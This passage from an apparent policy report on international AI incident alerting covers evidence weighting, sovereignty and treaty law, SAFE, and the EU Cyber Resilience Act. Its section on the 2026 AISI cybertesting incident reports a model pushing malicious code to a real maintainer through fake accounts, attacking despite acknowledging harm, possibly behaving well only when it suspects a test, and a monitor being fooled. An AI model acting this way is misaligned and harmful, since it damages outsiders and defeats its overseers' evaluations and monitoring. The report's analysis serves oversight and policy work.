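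Confidentiality limits what a provider may pass on. A provider promises its customers privacy in its contracts, and would lose business if it readily discussed them with an international body. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act also generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of customers' communications without consent. It makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, but only for disclosures to American government bodies, so an alerting body in Geneva wouldn't qualify. The Act does let providers give other customer records to recipients outside the American government. On that reading, an American provider could tell the body when its customer's machines contacted the hospital, but not what they sent.

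The developer could solve most of this by consenting, preferably in its cloud contract before any emergency. The body could also ask narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether certain machines contacted certain addresses between 8 p.m. and midnight. The answers would reveal very little about the rest of the customer's business.

### When the provider's evidence is independent

A provider's evidence is independent of the developer's if the provider collected it with its own equipment and would have reported something different if the developer had been wrong. Traffic records made before anyone raised the alarm meet this test well. A press statement that the provider is "aware of unauthorised activity by the customer's agents" fails it if the press office learned of the activity from the developer.

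In an intermediate case, the developer might give the provider a list of addresses to look for. The provider could then confirm from its records that the traffic existed, but a search of only those addresses would miss any victim the developer had left out.

A provider may also own part of the developer, or be the developer itself. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Google trains its own models on its own machines. These ties give the provider a reason to keep quiet about something the developer wants to hide, and in that case records from the hospital or an unrelated network operator would be better evidence. The provider's traffic record can still expose an honest mistake by the developer, because the ties don't make it less accurate.

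### What a second source is worth

An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose that one in ten alerts turns out to describe a severe incident. Before the body looks at any evidence, the odds that a new alert describes one are 1 to 9. Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the incident is severe ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

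The developer sends extracts from its logs, and evidence like this is six times as likely if the incident is severe as if it is not. The odds become 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6/15, or 40%. The cloud provider then reports traffic that is five times as likely if the incident is severe, whatever the developer's logs show. The odds become 30 to 9, and the probability rises to 30/39, about 77%.

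The same calculation is easier to follow with 100 alerts. This example assumes that evidence like the developer's turns up in 60% of severe incidents and 10% of the others, and that evidence like the provider's turns up in 50% of severe incidents and 10% of the others.

| | Severe | Not severe | Share that is severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Alerts with the developer's evidence | 6 | 9 | 40% |
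| Alerts with the provider's independent evidence as well | 3 | 0.9 | 77% |

If the provider only repeats what the developer told it, it would make the same statement whether or not the incident was severe. Its statement therefore multiplies the odds by one, which leaves the probability at 40%. A body that mistook the repetition for independent evidence would announce a probability of 77% based on a single source.

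Partly independent evidence falls between these two cases. If the provider's evidence is only twice as likely in a severe incident as otherwise, the probability rises to 57%. If the provider does its own search and finds nothing, the probability falls to about 27% under the assumptions in the table. The body should therefore ask providers to report their search results even when they find nothing.

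Accusations deserve less weight under the same method, because a company that blames a rival might produce its evidence almost as readily when the incident is minor. If the evidence is only twice as likely in a severe case as in a minor one, the probability that the incident is severe is 18% after the accusation, not 40%.

Nobody has the data to choose these numbers well, because there is no record of past AI alerts. A new body would have to guess at first and revise its guesses as cases accumulated.

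A warning also wouldn't always need to be 77% likely to be true to justify acting on it. Suppose that checking its systems would cost the hospital $10,000 and prevent $100,000 of damage if the warning is true. The check is worthwhile if that probability is above 10%. Disconnecting the hospital's whole network could endanger patients, so its managers might reasonably want a probability above 40% before doing that. The body could recommend the check after hearing from the developer, and wait to hear from the cloud provider before recommending anything drastic.

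### Two accounts of the same test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had its own incident in July 2026 while measuring how well AI models could hack simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran these tests with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but AISI (2026) treated it as a serious incident.

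AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 out-of-scope actions in ten of those runs, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports the unsanctioned behaviour in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

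On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of why it happened. Neither was disinterested, since Anthropic had trained the model and AISI had designed the test. XenoSpectrum notes that some of AISI's instructions wrongly prohibited using the network a model needed for the intended solution. To its credit, AISI had acknowledged in August that its test design partly enabled the behaviour, as The Record reported.

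Anthropic and AISI agreed about what Mythos 5 did. Both found that it behaved worse than any other model they compared and that newer models did much better, but they differed about the reason for the improvement. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better alignment training (training a model to act as its developers intend) may have contributed, whereas AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models had realised they were being tested.

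AISI's doubt came from its own experiments. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Anthropic's newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in 1% or less. But the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in a real hospital network.

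In September, Anthropic had reported a less flattering result for its newer models. It found that, in a simulation of one of its own earlier incidents, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two investigations used different scenarios, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, someone who read only one would get a very different idea of how far Anthropic had fixed the problem than someone who read only the other.

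Each investigator also had access that the other lacked. AISI could read the full reasoning of both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which a competitor could hardly expect to do. This let it show that the problem wasn't confined to one company. Of the two, only Anthropic knew how Mythos 5 had been trained. In September, Anthropic had searched its training data for the cause of the biased reasoning in its earlier incidents. It found no single cause, though adding more alignment training reduced the bias on a separate test.

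The two accounts aren't independent in the sense used in the probability example, because AISI and Anthropic worked from the same records and discussed their findings. They agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts while a larger group saw versions with sensitive information removed. An alerting body could copy that arrangement, but it should treat two reviews of the same log as weaker evidence than two separate logs. AISI is also giving the transcripts to METR for a third review.

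For anyone who has to check an alert, the most useful finding is that an agent can say an attack would do real harm and still carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 then usually said that attacking the maintainer would do real harm, but when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run. Even after the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

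An agent's record of its actions is much better evidence than its stated reasons for them. This matters because an alerting body would probably use AI to read the logs, as Anthropic did when it searched 481 million transcripts in August and September. One of Anthropic's monitoring tools would have missed the company's worst incident because it relied on the model's reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. A human should check the raw network records before the body tells the hospital that an alarm was false.

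All this took almost three months, so a second investigation of this kind can improve a report but not an alert.

### Who should investigate

Several proposals would have outsiders check what companies report. *Position* (2024), a paper on gaps in the disclosure of AI security flaws, proposed that an independent third party oversee incident reporting and guide the affected organisations. It warned that investigators would have to protect intellectual property in data and models, and determine who is responsible for each flaw. Both problems would arise as soon as an alerting body asked for an agent's logs.

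METR already does some of this work, on terms that vary a good deal. For Anthropic's own break-ins, Anthropic gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed its employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. For a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR worked only from the company's internal document. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. But an alerting body shouldn't accept a veto, even one that nobody uses, because the public might never learn of a review that a company had blocked.

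### The SAFE exchange and the aviation model

The most developed industry proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), from the Open Secure AI Alliance. The alliance is a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). Participants in SAFE would have to disclose certain failures of their AI agents and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) put the draft out for comment on 4 August. It says that reports would be confidential, affected organisations would get timely notice, and no single company or part of the industry should control the findings.

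According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would give a company 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. If the developer in the invented case used all the time allowed, it would report Saturday night's agents to the exchange on Thursday. SAFE would be more useful for learning from incidents than for stopping them, although its rule on preserving records would help with both.

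SAFE is modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of near misses and small failures from pilots and others in American aviation. Gabriel Accascina, a former UN development official and pilot, wrote about the comparison for CircleID. He once flew into the edge of restricted airspace after a garbled radio call. He reported himself because the report went to NASA, a public agency that can't punish pilots, rather than to the aviation regulator or an employer. NASA protected his identity, and filing promptly gave him limited immunity.

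Accascina's main criticism is that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run the exchange, governments and standards bodies would be "non-controlling observers", and the draft gives no role to any international public institution. He thinks legitimacy is hard to add afterwards. The private-sector-led system for managing internet names and addresses began in 1998, and he reckons its legitimacy did not catch up until 2016.

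Accascina is right about the gap, and it's more serious for alerts than for lessons. A board of rival companies may be neutral between its members and still prefer that outsiders, such as the hospital in country B, hear as little as possible. But he wants public institutions only to help define incidents and spread anonymised lessons, without a veto or access to confidential reports, so an international body would still not receive the alerts.

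Flores, in his comment on the article, doubts that the aviation model would transfer at all. He expects lawmakers to be reluctant to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escapes. He adds that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without waiting for the pilot's report, which gives them leverage that an AI body dependent on volunteers lacks. Accascina conceded that this was a very good point but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record. Evidence from cloud providers would reduce the problem, because they can notice some incidents without the developer's help.

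Flores's doubt about immunity is easier to answer, because the protection for pilots is narrower than it sounds. The regulator waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no accident or crime, and the pilot generally has to file a report within ten days. Agents loose in a hospital would be closer to an accident, which American aviation handles differently. The airline must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately and preserve the flight recorders and other records. The Board investigates but doesn't punish, and courts may not use its accident reports in suits for damages, though victims can still prove their case with other evidence.

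An AI law could follow the same division, keeping the text of an honest alert out of court if it was sent promptly, but leaving the logs available to victims and prosecutors. The developer could then warn the hospital on Saturday night without the warning being used against it in court, and the hospital could still sue. A company that knowingly sent a false alert, or destroyed its logs after sending a true one, would lose the protection.

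## Sovereignty objections and the replies

Even if the alerting body confirms everything in the developer's alert, country A's government may say that the developer had no right to send it. Governments usually base this objection on sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and affairs. But countries B and C are sovereign too, and the agents are inside their hospitals and ports.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

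The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN debate that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control" (Axios, 2025). A United States statement to the UN's disarmament committee that year called such efforts counterproductive and insisted on respect for national sovereignty. At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi the following February, Kratsios (2026) argued that AI governance must be local because it should serve the needs of particular people.

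Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies that try to govern, but open to closer work with other countries on some technology and cybersecurity issues. The administration has since agreed to set up an incident channel with China. It therefore seems to accept that governments should warn each other, and to object mainly to a body that could give orders to governments or their companies. The United States might accept an alerting body without rule-making powers, though probably not soon. It would also care who ran the body. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that the American AI Action Plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a key policy.

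China has been much friendlier to the UN. In *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, Ma (2025) welcomed the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue as important platforms for cooperation. In April 2026, a Chinese envoy in Vienna called the UN the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Envoy* (2026). In September, The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) described China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China is also building its own institution. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai.

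China's support for a UN role in AI does not commit it to direct reporting by companies. Its statements are mostly about governments meeting at the UN, and its rules forbid companies from giving a foreign organisation the details of an unpublished software flaw. A government can want a strong UN role in AI and still want to approve every message its companies send there.

Other governments don't divide neatly into supporters and opponents of the UN either. On 25 November 2026, a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution on AI governance. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and that both the United States and the European Union objected. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) adds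 that Russia introduced the draft, which may explain some of the opposition. The EU already makes companies report to its own AI Office, so it can't have been objecting to AI regulation as such. Still, governments that split this badly over a forum for discussion will find it harder to agree on a body that handles emergencies.

### Who speaks for a country

Suppose a developer based in country A tells the alerting body that its AI agents have attacked a port in country C. C's government will demand an explanation from A's government, not from the developer. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that international law does not bind companies, so if the attack leads to a claim under international law, A will have to answer it. A government that carries this legal risk has a fair reason to want control over what other governments are told.

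But the developer's alert isn't a statement by country A. International law doesn't normally attribute a private company's acts to its home state unless the state directs or controls them. Just Security likewise considers the actions of AI agents not directly attributable to a state. The alert form could include a line saying that the sender speaks only for itself.

States also let companies deal with international bodies when it suits them. Many investment treaties allow a foreign company to bring a claim against a government before an international tribunal without its home state's permission. The European Court of Human Rights also hears complaints from companies. These examples show that an international body can hear a company without giving it the status of a state, though they don't show that companies have a natural right to be heard, since states first agreed to both arrangements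 by treaty.

The objection is a good reason for the developer to tell A's government at once, and for the alerting body to ask A before it reports A's position to anyone. It is a weak reason to require A's approval for a factual warning about the developer's own agents. A's legal obligations may even favor the warning, since they arguably include a duty to warn.

### The duty to warn, from the Corfu Channel onwards

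On 22 October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and 45 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove that Albania had laid the mines or colluded with Yugoslavia, which Britain suspected of laying them. In 1949 the International Court of Justice still held Albania responsible, by eleven votes to five, because Albania must have known about the mines. According to the court's summary of the judgment, *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, the nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, the minelayers would have needed at least two hours, and Albanian lookouts would have seen them. Albania therefore had a duty to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships.

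The court derived this duty from three principles, reproduced in IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016): elementary considerations of humanity, the freedom of maritime communication, and every state's obligation not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The maritime principle has no obvious equivalent for AI, but the other two could apply if AI agents running on machines in one country attacked a hospital in another.

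The state's responsibility depends on what it knew. Country A may know nothing about the agents until the developer reports them, and a government that wants to avoid responsibility might prefer not to hear. A time-stamped alert in an international body's files would make it much harder for A to claim later that nobody had told it. The court also let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, because a state's exclusive control of its territory can make direct proof impossible to get. A hospital that can't see the developer's logs has much the same difficulty getting direct proof.

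Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the channel for mines without Albania's consent, partly to secure them as evidence. The court also found, unanimously, that this sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, although Albania's failure to carry out its duties was an extenuating circumstance. By analogy, country B would have a weak legal case for breaking into the cloud provider's machines in country D to stop the agents. International law thus protects A and D from B intervening on its own, which leaves B dependent on a warning. It seems unreasonable for A to rely on its sovereignty both to keep B out and to keep it uninformed.

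### The 2001 articles on prevention

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote down a broader duty to prevent cross-border harm in 2001. Its 19 articles, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in another country. If they applied to AI, they would work roughly as follows:

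| Article | What the state where the activity takes place must do | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least minimise the risk | A regulates how developers test dangerous agents |
| 8 | If its assessment finds such a risk, tell the states likely to suffer harm, and wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity | Hardly workable, because the agents could reach almost any country |
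| 11 | Give documented reasons if another state asks for notification and it refuses | B asks A about suspicious traffic |
| 17 | Notify affected states of an emergency "without delay" and by the fastest means | A warns B and C on Saturday night |

The articles bind only states, so the developer would have no duty under them. They might bind D as well as A, since the engineers work in one country and the machines run in the other. According to the International Law Commission's commentary (2001), when several states have jurisdiction over an activity, each must comply, so neither government could leave the warning to the other.

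The duty to prevent harm is one of *due diligence*: a state must make a proper effort but doesn't guarantee the result. A proper effort can include passing better laws. When a fire at the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed to regulate the industry adequately. The commentary also cites the Alabama arbitration, about warships that the Confederacy obtained from Britain during the American Civil War. The tribunal criticised Britain for relying on the limits of its domestic law instead of amending it. A government today couldn't easily excuse its silence by saying that no statute required its AI companies to inform it.

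These articles are still a draft. The General Assembly "took note" of them, according to the commission's rapporteur for the project (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*), and the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) listed no UN treaty based on them. But parts of them reflect binding law. The International Court of Justice recognised a general duty to prevent environmental damage abroad in 1996, and in 2025 it confirmed due diligence as the standard, according to a summary from the University of Auckland. Treaties on nuclear accidents, marine pollution, oil spills and international rivers contain rules on emergency notice like those in Article 17.

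### Why the law on AI is unsettled

The biggest obstacle to applying the articles to AI is the requirement that an activity cause harm through its "physical consequences". Under the commission's commentary, the link between the activity and the harm must follow from the nature of the activity, "in response to a natural law". Smoke that drifts across a border easily meets this test. The runaway agents send data, which does damage because the hospital's computers act on it. If ventilators stop, the harm to patients is physical, but it reaches them in a way that isn't much like drifting smoke. If the agents only copy records, it's hard to find any physical consequence.

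The commission added this limit mainly to exclude harm from economic and monetary policies, so a court might not apply it strictly to an attack on a hospital, though this is uncertain.

Another difficulty, according to Just Security, is that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, and AI agents can behave unpredictably. Unforeseeability was a stronger defence before the summer of 2026. Under the commentary, states should also keep looking for activities that carry serious risks, and after several publicised break-outs a government can hardly say it had no reason to look.

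Legal scholars mostly argue for a duty to control AI rather than present it as established law. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care over the agents that companies develop and deploy on their territory. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) go further in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, arguing that states must already regulate AI to reduce the threat of human extinction. They base this duty on the right to life and on the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty doesn't excuse delay when the possible damage is irreversible, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, a duty to prevent extinction wouldn't determine whom A must call about a hospital. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that the core questions of responsibility and compensation for cross-border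 AI harm remain poorly developed.

Country B's best argument probably comes from the Corfu Channel judgment, which has no physical-consequences test. B could argue that A had to warn it once A knew about the agents. But B might need years to win that case, and winning would not give the developer the right to send its own alert.

Governments could remove much of the doubt by agreeing on explicit rules. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes that national AI safety institutes commit to exchanging incident data within 24 to 48 hours when harm crosses a border. Separate agreements between governments would require each government to respond within its domestic powers. These rules would give A a clear duty to warn B, but only after the developer had told A.

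### Military secrets and unpatched flaws

An alert from a developer with defence contracts might show a foreign intelligence service how the developer's AI agents escaped, and perhaps how to make similar agents escape from military systems. It might also describe an unfixed software flaw. An international body would employ people from many countries, and some might pass information to their governments. Country A can't get the details back once the developer has sent them, so checking the alert before other states receive it would come too late.

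This is a serious objection to sending certain details, but a first alert rarely needs them. Country A could agree with its developers in advance on what they must leave out. If the software flaw matters to the defence, the developer can give the details to the company that makes the software.

The 2001 articles strike a similar balance. Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, but requires it to share as much as it can. The commentary suggests this includes a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of possible harm. It calls the exception narrow and applies it to the articles on routine information, without mentioning the article on emergencies. But Article 14 itself doesn't contain that limit, and governments would surely claim the exception in an emergency too.

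Sometimes there may be nothing a company can safely report. If the agents escaped from a secret military project, even a list of their targets could reveal what the project was for. A treaty would probably have to exempt such systems from direct reporting, and the affected states would have to rely on A's government to warn them.

### Companies and diplomatic crises

Suppose the port is in country C, A's main rival. The developer reports that its agents are inside the port's systems and wrongly adds that they seem to be following instructions from somebody in A's government. C puts its forces on alert. Voters in A can remove a minister who mishandles such a crisis, but not the developer's chief executive, who may know nothing about relations with C.

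Companies can already cause this crisis by telephoning the port or publishing a blog post. OpenAI apologised to Australia for the delay, not for bypassing Washington. But Australia is a close US ally, and a rival government might react very differently. Still, a confidential message to a staffed office is less likely to cause a crisis than a public post or a call to the wrong person.

Staying silent is also dangerous, because if C finds the agents before anyone explains them, it may assume that A's government sent them. A company that decides not to warn C is no more accountable to voters than one that does, and C's citizens can't vote out either the company's managers or A's government.

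The answer to poor accountability is therefore to hold the sender responsible under A's law, which could punish any duty officer who knowingly sends a false alert. The alerting body could also keep guesses about motives separate from facts about traffic, and warn C's technical staff before any politician makes a speech. A body that automatically forwarded the developer's mistaken remark would be much more dangerous than one that only received it.

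### A few firms and most of the world's governments

Direct reporting could give the largest AI companies a kind of access that most countries lack. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite an ITU finding that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI. More than 150 countries have no such data centres. Camelli and de Mooij fear that smaller states will end up negotiating with companies whose technical advantages give them political influence. If those companies can also report directly to an international body, they may decide which incidents it notices and how it first understands them.

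Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, also complain about AI executives attending meetings once reserved for states. They want companies to be heard but not to set the terms. Their proposed international AI agency would support common standards for incident reporting and offer a trusted place to share information about frontier risks, so they don't object to companies supplying facts.

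The concern is legitimate, but reporting through home governments would make the concentration worse in one respect. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has about 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If only home governments could send alerts, the US and Chinese governments would control the warnings about most frontier systems. Institutions in other countries, such as a hospital in Kenya, have little influence over OpenAI or Alibaba and no more over those two governments.

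The Grok scandal shows how little an affected state can do alone. Indonesia banned the chatbot over its sexualised images but couldn't compel action anywhere else, as Just Security notes. Grok's developer, xAI, stopped the practice only where it was illegal.

An alerting body could avoid giving companies a privileged voice by requiring them to supply information without giving them a role in its decisions. Developers would get an acknowledgement of their alert, but no vote, no right to classify their own incident and no say over what other states hear. Affected states, victims and outside researchers should be able to start an inquiry on the same terms. The body would also need public funding, because staff who depend on a few large donors may hesitate to question them.

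Poorer countries might want more than this. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that most governments won't accept binding rules on extreme AI risks unless they also get access to the technology. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which promised peaceful technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons, and he warns that many of them think the promise fell short. The bargain makes sense for limits on building advanced AI but seems less necessary for warnings, since a country with no AI industry gives up almost nothing by joining and gains protection. Stauffacher himself lists common formats for incident reports among the voluntary measures.

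### When home law permits, ignores or forbids the alert

Whatever the merits of these arguments, the developer's lawyers will want to know on Saturday night whether the company may legally send the alert. The answer depends on country A's law:

- *The law permits direct reporting.* A statute names the alerting body as a lawful recipient, sets out what the company may send and protects an honest alert from lawsuits. No country can do this in full yet, because there is no body to name.
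- *The law is silent.* In most legal systems, a company may do what no law forbids, so the developer can send the alert. American developers are roughly in this position, and they already report to the EU's AI Office without Washington's permission. But silence gives them no protection. A customer could sue over a breach of confidentiality, and laws on classified information, exports of sensitive technology and customers' communications still restrict the content.
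- *The law forbids it.* China's rule on software flaws bars some of the most useful details, though not necessarily the bare news of a break-in. A broad law on state secrets could cover the whole alert. A developer that sent it anyway would be asking employees who live in country A to risk prosecution.

A treaty can't override such a prohibition if A hasn't joined. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent. Suppose B, C and 50 other countries set up the alerting body and A stays out. They can instruct the body to accept the developer's alert, and they can promise not to use it against the developer in their own courts. They can't stop A's prosecutors or make A's judges dismiss a lawsuit. The developer's headquarters, managers and most of its money are in A, so protection elsewhere would help much less than protection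 in A. Sending the alert through a subsidiary in B might help a little, but A could still punish the parent company.

Even if A signs the treaty, its promise of immunity may not protect a developer in A's courts. In some countries, a treaty has no effect in court until the legislature passes a law to carry it out. The United States needs such a law for some treaties but not others. In *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008, the US Supreme Court accepted that a judgment of the International Court of Justice created an international obligation for the United States, but held that the judgment was not automatically enforceable in American courts. A developer would be wise to wait for a domestic statute before relying on a treaty's promise of immunity.

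Companies therefore need their home state's consent to have reliable protection, but the state can give it in advance, as states can under the ITU's shortcut for membership applications.

### The pressure a government can apply

A company may also have reasons to stay silent that are not written in any reporting law. In 2026 Anthropic asked for assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

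The courts have disagreed about this. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

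The dispute shows how much a government can do to a company without banning anything, though it had nothing to do with incident alerts and doesn't show that Washington would punish a company for sending one. Tanner and colleagues describe another means of pressure, a June 2026 presidential memorandum that orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. A developer that depends on government contracts might ask permission before sending an alert even if the law plainly said it didn't need to.

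A law against retaliation would help, though officials can usually find another reason to drop a supplier. Anthropic could at least sue and win part of its case, but a Chinese developer in a similar dispute could hardly expect a court to rule against the central government.

### Sending an alert and releasing it

Of the four objections, only secrecy counts directly against sending a report to the alerting body, because a foreign intelligence service could learn something from the report before that body had decided what to do with it. This risk justifies banning particular details from reports and exempting secret military systems, but it doesn't justify letting a government veto the news that AI agents have entered a hospital's systems.

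The fear of a diplomatic crisis and the complaint that companies can't speak for countries are mainly objections to automatic release, in which the body would pass on a company's report without checking it or consulting anyone. In the second case, the harm comes if C's government mistakes the developer's account for A's official position. Checking the alert, labelling its source and giving A a short time to comment would deal with most of both problems, and the developer wouldn't have to wait for any of these steps before sending the alert.

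Concern about corporate influence counts against letting companies be the only ones who can raise an alarm. It counts especially against automatic release of reports, because a firm could then send an accusation against a competitor to every government in the world within minutes. It isn't a reason to prefer either the company or its home government as the sender.

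## Notifying the government and the international body together

A company can send the same alert to both its government and an international body. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required something close to this from makers of software and connected devices since 11 September 2026. The Act is the best working model of parallel notification, and it also allows information to be held back.

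The Act covers "products with digital elements", from smart doorbells to office software, and wasn't written for runaway AI agents. Manufacturers must report any *actively exploited vulnerability*, a flaw that attackers are already using, and any *severe incident* that weakens a product's security, such as an attacker slipping malicious code into the manufacturer's updates.

The developer in the invented case would probably have nothing to report, because its agents are attacking other people's systems while its own products work normally. The company that makes the hospital's software might have to report if the agents got in through a flaw in it. But the legal definition requires a "malicious actor", and it's unclear whether an AI agent that nobody told to attack counts as one.

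### One form and two recipients

The manufacturer fills in a form on a web platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The form goes to ENISA and to a national response team at the same moment. Article 14 of the regulation, whose official text is on EUR-Lex, sets the deadlines:

| Message | Deadline | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | Countries where the product is available and, for an incident, whether the manufacturer suspects a malicious or unlawful act |
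| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the manufacturer becomes aware | General nature of the flaw or incident, what users can do, and how sensitive the information is |
| Final report on a vulnerability | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | Severity, impact, any known attacker and the fix |
| Final report on a severe incident | One month after the fuller notification | Severity, impact, likely cause and countermeasures |

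The early warning is an alert in the strict sense because it is short and due before anyone has to know the cause. A manufacturer that breaks the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. Under Article 17, notifying doesn't in itself increase the manufacturer's liability, but this doesn't prevent the report from being used in court.

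The manufacturer normally reports to the response team of the EU country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. If it has no such base in the EU, the regulation sets an order of alternatives, starting with the country of its authorised representative and ending with the country where it has the most users. A manufacturer therefore can't choose the most lenient government, as satellite operators can.

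This rule also limits what we can learn from the Act about home states. An American software company with its European base in Dublin would report to the Irish team and to ENISA, neither of which is part of its home government. The Act therefore tests parallel notification only for European companies. For American companies, it works more like their direct reports to the AI Office.

### Who may delay the warning

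The national team must pass the notification "without delay" to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available. Under Article 16 it may wait in exceptional circumstances, on cybersecurity grounds and for no longer than strictly necessary. If it waits, it must immediately tell ENISA why and when it expects to share the notification.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation supplementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2025) spells out the grounds. The team must first conclude that sharing would create more cybersecurity risk than benefit, and that ordinary handling rules, such as a marking that limits who may read the message, wouldn't solve the problem. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

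- The manufacturer expects to have a fix or guidance for users within 72 hours. If it misses that date, the team must share the notification.
- The notification contains enough detail for someone to build an attack from it. The team may wait until a fix or other effective protection is available.
- The team can give its counterparts enough information to protect themselves without sending everything. The full text follows when effective protection is available.
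- The team is the go-between in a confidential disclosure of the flaw, and the parties haven't yet agreed to release it.

A team can also withhold a notification from one counterpart that has been hacked or can't keep secrets. If the platform itself is compromised, the team can stop sharing through it until ENISA restores it.

Only the first condition sets a time limit in hours. A report of a flaw that is easy to exploit and hard to fix could therefore stay with one government for months. An AI treaty that copied this rule could let a government withhold an alert indefinitely, because there may never be a patch for a swarm of agents. The condition on partial sharing is a better model. If officials worry about one paragraph of an alert, they can withhold that paragraph and share the rest.

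### What ENISA still sees

ENISA normally still has the full notification while a national team delays sharing it with other countries. The regulation has a separate, stricter exception that can limit what ENISA sees, though ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* treats the two exceptions as one.

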